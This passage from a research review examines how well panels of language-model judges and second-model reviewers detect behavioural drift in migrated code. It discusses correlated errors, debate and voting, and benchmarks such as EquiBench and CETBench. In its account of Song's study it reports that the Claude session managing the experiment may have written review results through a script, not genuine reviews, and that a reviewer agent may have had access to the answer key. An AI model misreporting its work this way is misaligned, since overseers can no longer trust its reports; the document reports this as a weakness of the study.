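These results do not directly contradict Kohli's, which come from other datasets. The main comparison tests the new method only against other voting rules, not against the best single judge, which was harder for Kohli's panel to beat. The method also needs many votes to learn from, covering 1,000 to 3,000 items in these tests, so it suits a large migration better than an occasional review.

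### What agreement is worth

People often accept an answer when every judge gives it and look more closely when the judges differ. Kohli's MNLI results partly support this habit, since disagreement was a useful warning. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and when any of them dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. But independent judges would be unanimously wrong on only about 0.02% of such items, so someone who trusted unanimity because they assumed independence would badly underestimate the risk.

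*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied a simpler form of agreement by asking the same model the same question 50 times. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models to science and competition mathematics questions. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement and correctness put the questions in the same order.

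The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most misleading in its consistency. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and its usual answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, run on the same questions, was wrong on 36% of the ones it answered that consistently.

Ding also ran a small comparison of models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed the same 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. With Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was 6 of 12, too few to rule out chance.

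*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows how shared errors limit a vote. In this 2026 benchmark of multiple-choice legal questions, models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

### Letting the judges confer

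If at least one judge on the panel usually has the right answer, discussion might lead the others to adopt it. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three small open models, putting three copies of the same model in each group. The copies answered separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answered again over several rounds. In a control condition, the copies had the same number of rounds to reconsider but did not see one another's answers.

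Compared with a vote on the initial answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for two of the models and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for the third. It also made unanimous errors more common, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with solitary reconsideration. After twelve rounds, three debaters had between 1.02 and 1.07 effective votes by the formula Kohli used, while three copies working alone had between 1.70 and 2.10.

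Batra and colleagues also interrupted the models after they had read the other answers but before they wrote any reasoning of their own. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answers that changed in debate had already switched to the new choice by then, compared with 22% of those that changed when the model reconsidered alone. The reasoning written afterwards therefore could not have caused many of these changes.

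Discussion mostly strengthens whatever view the group starts with. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) ran groups of open models on multiple-choice questions. On a set built around common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right ended with the right answer 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, while groups that began mostly wrong ended with it at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 members made no difference, and mixed groups scored below their best member. Hu argues that the problem is hard to avoid because telling a helpful correction from a harmful one requires knowing whether the model's original answer was right. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also finds, across several datasets, that correct majorities usually survive a debate and wrong ones persist more often than they recover.

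Losing disagreement may be the greater problem for a reviewing panel. In the debates reported in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round removed almost all dissent, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. An outside check could correct errors before the debate but had no effect afterwards. Most of the loss of dissent came from models reconsidering and from seeing one another's bare answers, and the arguments added little. A panel that reviews a migration should therefore record each verdict before any reviewer sees another's, and send the disputed functions for a closer check.

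### From language inference to code

Nearly all of these judges worked on language inference, exam questions or general statements, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review. The 60% and 87% figures cannot carry over to reviewers who answer yes or no, because they describe how often two failing models choose the same wrong option out of several, and a yes-or-no reviewer has only one way to be wrong. The relevant measure for those reviewers is how often they fail on the same items.

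Kohli's error correlation of 0.39 covers all items together. Assessing a panel that looks for drift requires the correlation on drifted outputs alone, because shared false rejections waste time but don't let errors through. Gorbett and colleagues' work on false claims comes closer, since it counts only mistaken acceptances. The average correlation there was 0.25 for written answers, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. At that level, two reviewers who each miss 31.7% of drift would both approve about 15% of it.

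Tests suggest that models also fail together when writing code. Chen gave 63 hard programming problems to 18 models and ran their solutions. The correlation between pairs of models was modest, at 0.27, but all 18 failed on the same five problems (7.9%). A vote cannot choose a correct answer that no member gave. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that all 52 models missed, but when the answer options were removed from 79 of the questions, every model tested failed on the same 10. Guessing among a few options can therefore hide a shared lack of knowledge. The same can happen in yes-or-no review, where a reviewer that does not understand a faulty function may still reject it by luck.

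Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, add that picking the program most similar to the others often selects a common mistake. They call this a "popularity trap". But both studies concern writing code, not reviewing it.

The migration study gives reasons to expect both more and less overlap than in Kohli's panel. Most approvals of drifted code involved numbers, so if reviewers share a few false beliefs about division, the whole panel could approve the same functions. Reviewers may also share a standard. If all of them accept 2.0 as a replacement for 2, they will approve that change unanimously, however large the panel is.

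However, error rates varied far more among the reviewers in that study than among Kohli's judges, whose error rates on MNLI were all between 28% and 36%. If any reviewer can veto, the panel misses drift only when every reviewer approves it, so adding a reviewer that approves only 5% of drift caps the panel's misses at 5%, however correlated the reviewers' errors are. Under a majority rule, two reviewers that miss more drift could still outvote it.

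The choice of reviewers therefore matters more than their number, and that choice is easier for code. Finding the best judge requires items with known answers. In language inference, this meant collecting 100 human labels per item, but for code a behavioural oracle can supply the answers. A team could run its candidate reviewers on functions that already have good tests, measure their error rates and how much their errors overlap, and then decide whether a second opinion is worthwhile for functions without such tests. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items, so the trial need not be large.

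## A second model as reviewer, and juries that must agree

The smallest panel is the model that did the work plus one outside model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether the outside model finds errors that the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error made a working-day calculator count Saturdays.

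The experiment compared ten ways of reviewing this work. In four of them, Claude was the reviewer. It reviewed each piece in the session where it had written it, in a second pass in that session, in a new session that included the original request, or in a new session that included only the work. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did the review, with or without the original request. Each method covered all 30 pieces three times, for a total of 900 sessions.

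### Scoring a list of findings

These reviewers listed errors instead of answering yes or no, so they need a different score. Precision is the share of the reported findings that are real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer reports. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer reports eight findings, which include two of the five planted errors. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 31%. Low precision or low recall pulls F1 down, so a reviewer cannot score well by flagging every line.

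The table shows the main results in percent. Song scored each session separately and then averaged the scores, so the F1 column differs slightly from the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code | F1 on tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and request | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 40.7 |
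| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 23.4 | 38.1 |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 40.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude, original session | Whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 37.0 | 22.3 |
| Claude, second pass in original session | Conversation and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 31.9 | 19.2 |

Every reviewer missed most of the errors. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude reviewing in a new session was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0% when it saw the request and 27.0% when it did not, which was no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session.

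### What the second reviewer added

Two reviews by different models matched more errors than two reviews by Claude. One Claude review in a new session and one GPT-5.4 review, each given only the work, together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two such Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

The benefit may not have come from mixing models. A single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as both Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces where no session failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, but the difference was not statistically significant. A team with access to GPT-5.4 might do almost as well by running it twice.

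The 56.7% is the best result among the possible pairings. The main comparison uses the first of Claude's three runs in new sessions, which matched 56 errors, while the other two matched 37 and 29. Across all the runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% and pairs of Claude reviews between 30.0% and 42.7%, so every mixed pair did better than every Claude pair. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

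Song used the Jaccard index to measure how much the reviewers' findings overlapped. The index is the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so the index is 35/85, or 41.2%. If they had found errors independently, they would have shared about 24. They therefore also tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation of about 0.31, not far below the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine judges.

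Two Claude reviews in new sessions had an average index of 52.2%, compared with 46.1% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 36.5% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a low index can just mean that one reviewer finds few errors. If one reviewer finds 50 errors and another finds 20 of those and no others, the index is 40% even though the second review added nothing.

On the tutorials, all six methods with an outside model scored higher than all four with Claude, but on code, Claude in a new session scored highest. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code may understand its patterns better, but this is a guess. There were also only ten pieces of each kind.

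Claude's higher F1 on code came from precision. GPT-5.4, when it saw the request, found 40.0% of the errors planted in code, and Claude found 36.7%. But only 35.6% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, compared with 46.9% of Claude's. If a missed change does much more harm than a false alarm, as it often does in a migration, the higher F1 does not make Claude the better choice.

Outside models also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. By a keyword count, about 9% of their unmatched findings were of this kind, and most of those were false claims that a feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer with outdated knowledge of a programming language could similarly reject a correct migration.

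### Weak points in the counts

A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It gave three points for naming the same line, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right type of error, and it counted a total of two or more as a match. A reviewer could therefore get credit for pointing to the right line while describing a different problem. If a reviewer reported a real defect that Claude had introduced by accident, the program counted the report as a false alarm. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's matches.

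The records of Claude's reviews are weaker than those of the outside models' reviews. The Claude session that managed the experiment copied the reviews into result files and kept no raw replies. In one run in the original session, 92% of the error descriptions also appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so they may not be genuine reviews. Song excluded that run and 14 failed outside reviews. GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer key, because it ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the key, but that does not rule out access.

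### Whether a fresh session helps

The audit weakened an earlier claim based on the same Claude reviews. In *Cross-Context Review*, first published in March, Song (2026) reported that Claude reviewed its work better in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work. Tsui's experiments gave some reason to expect this, because models corrected an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply.

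In the corrected version, F1 is 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one. The difference is not significant (p = 0.26), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good. The original claim was based on the first of three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2% and the original session 25.7%. In the second run, the original session scored higher, at 28.6% to 25.0%. In the third, the new session scored higher, at 23.7% to 19.4%, but the corrected version excludes the run that produced the 19.4%. Including it would make the overall difference significant, so the conclusion depends on how much one trusts that run.

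Song also found that a second pass in the original session does worse than a review in a new one, with an F1 of 21.7% against 28.6%. For the second pass, Claude was told that it might have missed something and asked to check again. Its precision was lower than in a single pass, which suggests that the request led it to raise more complaints without finding more errors. Language confounds the comparison between sessions, because Claude tended to write in Korean in the original session and in English in the new one.

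Starting a new session takes little effort, and nothing here suggests that it does harm. But Reddy and colleagues already used a separate request for self-review, and their models still approved 31.7% of the drifted code.

### A stronger reviewer or a different one

GPT-5.4 differs from Claude in its training and perhaps also in its skill as a reviewer. Song's experiment does not show which difference mattered, because Claude produced all the work and the experiment used only one outside model at each level of capability. Claude also planted the errors, which may have made them easier or harder for Claude to find. To separate skill from independence, researchers need to have several models review their own work and one another's.

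Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, came closer to this design. They used 37 open models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models judged their own answers, answers from related models and answers from unrelated ones, and they reasoned in writing before each verdict. The researchers measured the benefit of a review as

verifier gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

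On the semantic traps in the migration study, 60.3% of all outputs were good. Of the outputs approved in self-review, at best 82.7% were good, so self-review raised the share of good outputs by at most 22.4 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the reviewer came from a different model family and the smallest when a model judged itself. Models that solved more problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or a related model, but slightly less likely to approve those from unrelated models. Strong thinking models gained almost nothing from self-review, possibly because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

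This is better evidence than Song's that independence itself helps, although differences in capability still complicate the comparison. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, and those it makes may be harder for anyone to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, found this pattern among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two. GPT-5 caught its own errors more easily than Gemini's, even though it is a less independent reviewer of its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the stronger models' errors.

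The second reviewer should therefore come from a different family and be at least about as capable as the model that did the work. A cheap outside model may raise too many false alarms to be worth using, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's results suggest. For code migration, this is an inference, since Lu and colleagues included no programming tasks.

### Pooling findings and voting on a verdict

In Song's pairs, an error counted as found if either reviewer reported it. Kohli's judges each gave one answer for the whole item, and the majority decided. The two methods can lead to very different results when reviewers notice different things.

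Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied 18 reviews of code and related designs by one software team. Two to four models reviewed each piece independently, and a person, with help from Claude, decided which findings were real. None of the defects had been planted. Of the 154 confirmed issues, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model, so the team would have discarded them if it had acted only on findings that at least two models shared.

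Stone reports that models from one company covered 33.6% of the issues on average and models from two companies covered 57.1%. The difference overstates the benefit of a second opinion, because an issue counted as missed even when a company's models had never reviewed that piece of code. Stone's totals for each model imply that reviewers found about 51% of the issues in the code they reviewed, so part of the rise to 57.1% comes from reviewing more code. Even the 51% probably overestimates the share of defects a model finds, because the list of confirmed issues consists mostly of what the models found and omits defects they all missed.

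Pooling also keeps every reviewer's false alarms. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested automatic reviewers on 1,000 proposed software changes, half of which needed no correction. The reviewer with the highest F1 had a precision of 16.7%, so about five in six of its comments matched nothing in the benchmark's list of needed changes. Pooling several reviews raised F1, mainly by increasing recall, but someone still had to sort through the comments.

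That sorting is easier when a reviewer has to name the error. A developer can quickly test the claim that a function counts Saturdays as working days, but a bare NO doesn't show where to look. If a team skips the sorting and rejects any output that draws a complaint, pooling gives every reviewer a veto, and false rejections rise in the same way.

Song also compared same-model and mixed pairs on reviews that gave a single verdict for each response, using existing verdicts by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 3 Opus on ReaLMistake, a public collection of model responses that people had marked as right or wrong. A pair caught a faulty response if either reviewer rejected it. Mixed pairs caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the 649 faulty responses than two reviews by the model that had written the response, which is well within the margin of error. Mixing raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm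 rate for GPT-4's responses and lowered both for Llama 2's, so the outside reviewer may have changed how strict the pair was without adding much knowledge. The models date from early 2024, but this task resembles approving or rejecting a migrated function more closely than listing planted errors does.

### Unanimous juries for database queries

A jury that must agree gives every member a veto. In a study published in February 2026, researchers tested such juries on queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. They had 15 open models write queries for 82 requests and ran the queries to see which were correct. The six models that did best, including two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's CodeGemma and Meta's CodeLlama, then served as judges. They judged all 492 queries that the six had written, and were also shown the request and the structure of the database. The researchers tried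 all 63 possible juries of one to six members.

They ranked the juries by Youden's J, which in the terms used here is

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that approves everything scores 0. The best single judges scored just under 0.4. Some single judges approved almost all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.

The best juries of two or three still approved nearly all the good queries and kept false acceptance below about 60%, but their J was only slightly higher than that of single judges. This suggests that their members often approved the same wrong queries. Larger juries were safer mainly because they were stricter. Juries of four or five approved far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more good ones, and the jury of six continued this trend.

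The choice of models for a jury mattered as much as the number of them. Juries with both gpt-oss models were often among the best, while those with weaker query writers tended to rank near the bottom. CodeLlama's J was about 0 when it judged its own queries, but the larger gpt-oss model scored above 0.8 on the same queries. The strongest models also did well on juries that judged queries they had written themselves. Always excluding the model that wrote the query could therefore remove a good judge, so the researchers recommend testing juries with and without that model.

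The correct answers in this study came from running the queries, not from another model's opinion. But a wrong query can happen to return the right rows, so the answers still depend on the data in the database. All the requests concerned similar databases, so the best jury might be different for other kinds of databases.

A team that finds unanimity too strict could use a majority and distrust close votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) compared close votes with clearer ones on a panel of seven models judging code. The panel rejected 33.7% of the correct code in close votes, compared with 7.5% in the others, and approved 53.6% of the wrong code, compared with 39.1%. Checking only the close votes would therefore catch many false rejections but miss the many wrong programs that the panel approved by a clear vote.

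### Voting on formal statements

Models can also introduce drift when they translate a mathematical problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The computer can confirm that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. *TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026) gives an example much like the change in integer division. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 − 5 gives 0. One model did not allow for this when it translated a formula that could produce negative numbers, and this changed the formula's meaning.

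The TheoremForge system uses a language model to write the Lean statement and find a proof. Seven models then judge whether the statement matches the original problem, but the model that wrote the statement may not vote. DeepSeek-V3.2 appears twice among the seven, with and without thinking, and if either version wrote the statement, neither may vote. At most six judges therefore vote on any statement.

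Tao and Xu ran the system with Gemini 3 Flash on 2,000 problems and compared it with a baseline that used only two specialised models, one for statements and one for proofs. The table shows the share of all problems that passed under each rule.

| Requirement | TheoremForge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A valid proof, before any vote | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| Valid proof and at least one judge approves | 14.2% | 11.9% |
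| Valid proof and the majority rule passes it | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Valid proof and all judges approve | 6.2% | 4.2% |

TheoremForge proved 289 statements. A majority of the judges approved about 87% of them, but the judges unanimously approved only about 43%. Nobody with mathematical training checked a sample, so we don't know which figure is more accurate.

The "majority" in this study also includes ties, so three approvals from six judges are enough. The baseline excluded no judge, so its statements needed four approvals out of seven. This gives TheoremForge an advantage in the comparison, although the table alone does not show how many statements passed on a tie.

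Excluding the model that wrote a statement did not make the remaining judges independent of it. Gemini 3 Pro could still vote on statements by Gemini 3 Flash, and the two gave the same verdict 90% of the time, the highest rate for any pair. GPT-5.2 agreed least with the others, at between 54% and 72%. Tao and Xu see this as a reason to vote, because a majority limits the influence of one unusual judge. But if GPT-5.2 disagreed because it noticed changes that the others missed, then the majority outvoted the best reviewer. Someone would have to check the disputed statements to find out.

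### Specialist reviewers

A team can also try to make reviewers differ by giving each a separate job. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) originally argued that four specialists, for correctness, security, performance and style, find more bugs together than any of them finds alone. In the latest version of the paper, Rajan instead finds that the four specialists do not measurably help and that three runs of a single judge do better.

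The first version's own figures already gave reasons for doubt. Its specialists were programs that applied fixed rules to the code, without running it or consulting a language model. On 29 samples, the full team was right 72.4% of the time, but the correctness specialist alone was right 75.9% of the time. Rajan presented the team's lead of nearly 40 points over the specialists' average of 32.8% as the benefit of teamwork, but that average was low because the performance and style specialists were each right only 17.2% of the time.

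On a larger set of 99 samples, the team caught 76.1% of the faulty programs but also flagged half of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 68.7%. Because 71 of the samples contained bugs, a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 71.7%.

The specialists' scores correlated at only 0.05 to 0.25, much lower than those of Kohli's judges. Dividing the work made the reviewers different, but most of them were poor at detecting the bugs in the test. The same could easily happen in a migration, where a security or style specialist has little reason to notice that 5/2 now gives 2.5.

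## Reasoning before the verdict: tests on program equivalence and code judging

A team can have a single reviewer reason in writing before it decides, instead of adding reviewers. Reddy and colleagues did not test this, and the self-reviews they quote all open with the verdict, YES. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which models decide whether two programs behave the same way, or which of two programs is correct.

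### What the order changes

A language model samples its words from probability distributions, so a formula can express the difference between the two orders. Let x be the request, which includes both versions of the code, v the verdict and e the explanation. A verdict-first reviewer samples v from p(v | x), the distribution of verdicts given the request, and then e from p(e | x, v).

A reason-first reviewer draws some written reasoning r from p(r | x) and then draws the verdict from p(v | x, r). Its overall chance of reaching a particular verdict is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

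chance of v = Σ p(r | x) × p(v | x, r), summed over every possible r

Reasoning in writing before the verdict can help because a model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token. The written steps let it store intermediate results, such as the value each program returns, and use them later.

The formula also shows how reasoning can lower accuracy. Suppose a reviewer writes down the correct rule for division 80% of the time, then reaches the right verdict 95% of the time after the correct rule and 10% of the time after a wrong one. Overall, it is right 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10). Reasoning would therefore help a model whose immediate verdict would be right 60% of the time, but hurt one whose immediate verdict would be right 85% of the time.

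### Tracing 5/2

Suppose an old Python 2 function returns n / 2 for a whole number n, and the migrated Python 3 function contains the same line. A good reason-first review might go like this:

1. Choose an input, such as n = 5.
2. Work out the old result. Python 2 rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so the function returns 2.
3. Work out the new result. Python 3 keeps the fraction, so the function returns 2.5.
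4. Compare 2 with 2.5 and answer NO.

Every step can fail. A reviewer that chooses n = 4 gets 2 and 2.0, and may treat them as the same. One that misremembers Python 3, as M1 did in the migration study, gets 2 both times and approves the code after what looks like a careful calculation. A reviewer can also get both results right and then decide that the programs are equivalent because they use the same operator, an argument M1 also made.

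Even a perfect trace covers only one input, so a match is not enough to approve a migration, although a single difference is enough to reject it. If the new line were int(n / 2), both versions would return 2 for n = 5, and the difference would appear only for negative odd numbers. To choose a revealing input, the reviewer must already suspect what might have changed.

### Several chains and a vote

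Because the model draws its reasoning at random, a second attempt may go differently. Self-consistency uses this variation by having the same model review the same code several times, with fresh reasoning each time, and taking the most common verdict.

Let q be the chance that a single attempt approves a particular drifted function. If the attempts are independent, a vote of five approves it with probability

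10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The vote approves the function 16% of the time when q is 30%, and 84% of the time when q is 70%. Voting therefore makes occasional mistakes less likely, but it makes a mistake that already happens most of the time even more likely.

A reviewer's false acceptance rate can reflect random mistakes or consistent ones. If every drifted function has a 30% chance of approval on each attempt, a majority vote over five attempts cuts false acceptances roughly in half. But if the reviewer always approves the same 30 functions in 100 and rejects the other 70, voting changes nothing. A false belief about Python would produce the second pattern. Ding's results suggest that consistent mistakes are common, since GPT-4.1 often gave the same wrong answer in most of its 50 attempts at a question.

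### EquiBench

The large test closest to drift detection comes from Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*. They showed 17 models 2,400 pairs of programs and asked whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent. Half were, so guessing would score 50%. The pairs fall into six categories of 400:

- C programs from which a tool had removed some code. The pair is equivalent if the removed code had no effect.
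- CUDA programs, which run on graphics processors. In equivalent pairs, a compiler had reorganised the same calculation in different ways.
- Short assembly programs that an optimiser had rewritten. A formal proof confirmed the equivalent pairs, and failed tests identified the others.
- Python solutions to programming problems, in three categories: different algorithms, renamed variables, or both.

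The prompt defined equivalence for each category and told the model to answer only YES or NO. Three thinking models scored highest: OpenAI's o3-mini with 78.0%, DeepSeek-R1 with 73.5% and o1-mini with 71.5%. The best ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 65.6%. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early thinking model, scored only 60.3%, so thinking did not guarantee a good score.

Li and colleagues then tried to improve four of the models by adding to the prompt four worked examples, an instruction to think step by step, or both. The table shows accuracy in percent.

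| Model | Verdict only | Step by step | With examples | Step by step with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 62.5 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| o1-mini | 71.5 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.9 |

Step-by-step prompting lowered the accuracy of all three ordinary models by about 2 points. Each decline is close to what chance could produce with 2,400 pairs, but there is no sign of a benefit. The most useful comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share a base model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 63.3% when prompted to reason step by step, 10 points lower than DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason.

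Accuracy was lowest on the C and CUDA programs, where the best scores were 68.8% and 62.3%. These programs were also the longest, averaging 541 and 437 lines, while the snippets in the migration study had at most ten lines.

The errors were mostly false rejections in the two categories with the heaviest restructuring. On assembly code, o3-mini wrongly approved only 0.5% of the inequivalent pairs but rejected 30.5% of the equivalent ones. On CUDA programs, it approved 9.5% of the inequivalent pairs and rejected 72.5% of the equivalent ones. These results may overstate how cautious the models would be when reviewing a code migration, because the inequivalent CUDA pairs came from entirely different calculations, while a migration whose behavior has drifted looks much more like the original.

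A small follow-up suggests that o3-mini was less cautious about subtle changes. Li and colleagues took a pair of CUDA programs that it had correctly judged equivalent and made two altered versions, each missing one of two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. In both cases, o3-mini still judged the programs equivalent. It rejected the altered versions and correctly explained the faults only after the researchers hinted that such a command was missing.

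### Altered copies of the same program

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduces CETBench, a test that comes closer to a drifted migration. The researchers took Python solutions to easy contest problems and made one to five small changes to each pair of programs, such as turning a for loop into a while loop. Every type of change had a harmless version and a harmful one. They ran the contest tests to check that the harmless changes broke nothing and that the harmful ones made at least one test fail.

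Each of the 400 most relevant pairs began as two identical programs. In half of the pairs, later changes broke one program. The models judged each pair twice, once with a one-word answer and once with reasoning before the verdict. The published accuracies convert to these error rates.

| Model | False acceptance, one word | False acceptance, reasons first | False rejection, one word | False rejection, reasons first |
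|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% | 83.3% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 69.5% | 75.9% | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder approved almost every pair until the reasoning prompt led it to reject a few. GPT-4o became a much worse reviewer with that prompt, approving 69 of the 200 broken pairs instead of 38. Among the stronger models, only GPT-5.1 benefited. It wrongly rejected 1 of 200 sound pairs instead of 19, but it approved 14 broken pairs under either prompt.

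GPT-5-nano is a thinking model, which may explain why the prompt hardly affected it. GPT-5.1 can answer with or without thinking, and the published settings don't specify which it did. If it answered without thinking, its improvement is the best evidence here that asking a recent model to reason can help. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

These figures slightly understate how hard it is to catch silent drift. One type of harmful change renames a variable in some places but not others, which often makes the program crash. When Oza and colleagues left out these changes, false acceptance with one-word answers rose from 19.0% to 24.5% for GPT-4o and from 7.0% to 9.5% for GPT-5.1.

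To find out why reasoning hurt GPT-4o, the researchers read 50 cases in which it was right without reasoning and wrong with it. When the two programs were not equivalent, the written analysis often missed the altered line. In one example, a program kept two counters and the altered copy swapped them at one point, but GPT-4o judged the programs equivalent. The sample contains only failures, so it shows how reasoning goes wrong but not how often.

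The prompt may have contributed to this. Its instruction to reason through the "logic and structure" of both programs encourages a summary of what each one is for, which can be the same for a program and its broken copy. The prompt did not require a trace of a particular input like the one for 5/2, so the experiment provides little evidence about that more specific kind of review.

Oza and colleagues also tried telling the models what kinds of change to expect, with an example of each. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 19% to 42%. But this was a poor test of the idea, because the first example of a harmless change, as printed in the paper, reverses the program's output.

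Self-consistency did not help either. Oza and colleagues drew five answers per pair from each of the three small models and took the majority, apparently using the one-word prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder caught 28.3% of the broken copies with voting and 30.5% with a single answer. On most pairs all five answers were the same, so there were few random errors for the vote to correct.

### When the new program is written differently

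Migrations often restructure code, so a reviewer must also recognise when two very different programs do the same thing. CETBench includes pairs of correct solutions by different people. After harmless changes to the code, GPT-5.1 judged only 54.8% of these pairs equivalent when it gave a one-word answer, and 62.5% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 70.7% to 62.3%.

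Some of those rejections may be right. The question was whether the programs gave the same output for any input, but the prompt left out the problem description. Two solutions can both pass every contest test and still differ on inputs that the problem rules out, such as a negative number of players. EquiBench includes the description in its Python categories, which avoids this difficulty. A reviewer of migrated code also needs to know which inputs a function can receive. Otherwise, it may reject a sound rewrite over a case that never occurs.

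### Thinking models as judges of code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer. The tasks were to write a program, repair a faulty one or predict the correct output for a test. Strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the answers, so many of the errors were subtle. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer without running any code. Guessing would again score 50%.

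The general-purpose models were prompted to write their own solution first and then compare the two answers with it, so they too reasoned before the verdict, but they still did poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59.1% across the three tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B 57.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 54.8%. Among the thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 79.9% and QwQ-32B 76.4%. Even the small Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6%, compared with 56.4% for a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained specifically for judging.

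The thinking models were mostly newer, so part of their lead may come from other improvements. Two models derived from Qwen2.5 allow a closer comparison. Alibaba gave Qwen2.5-Coder 32B extra training on code, while DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek version averaged 67.7%, about 10 points more than the coding model.

Thinking did not make the judges dependable. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

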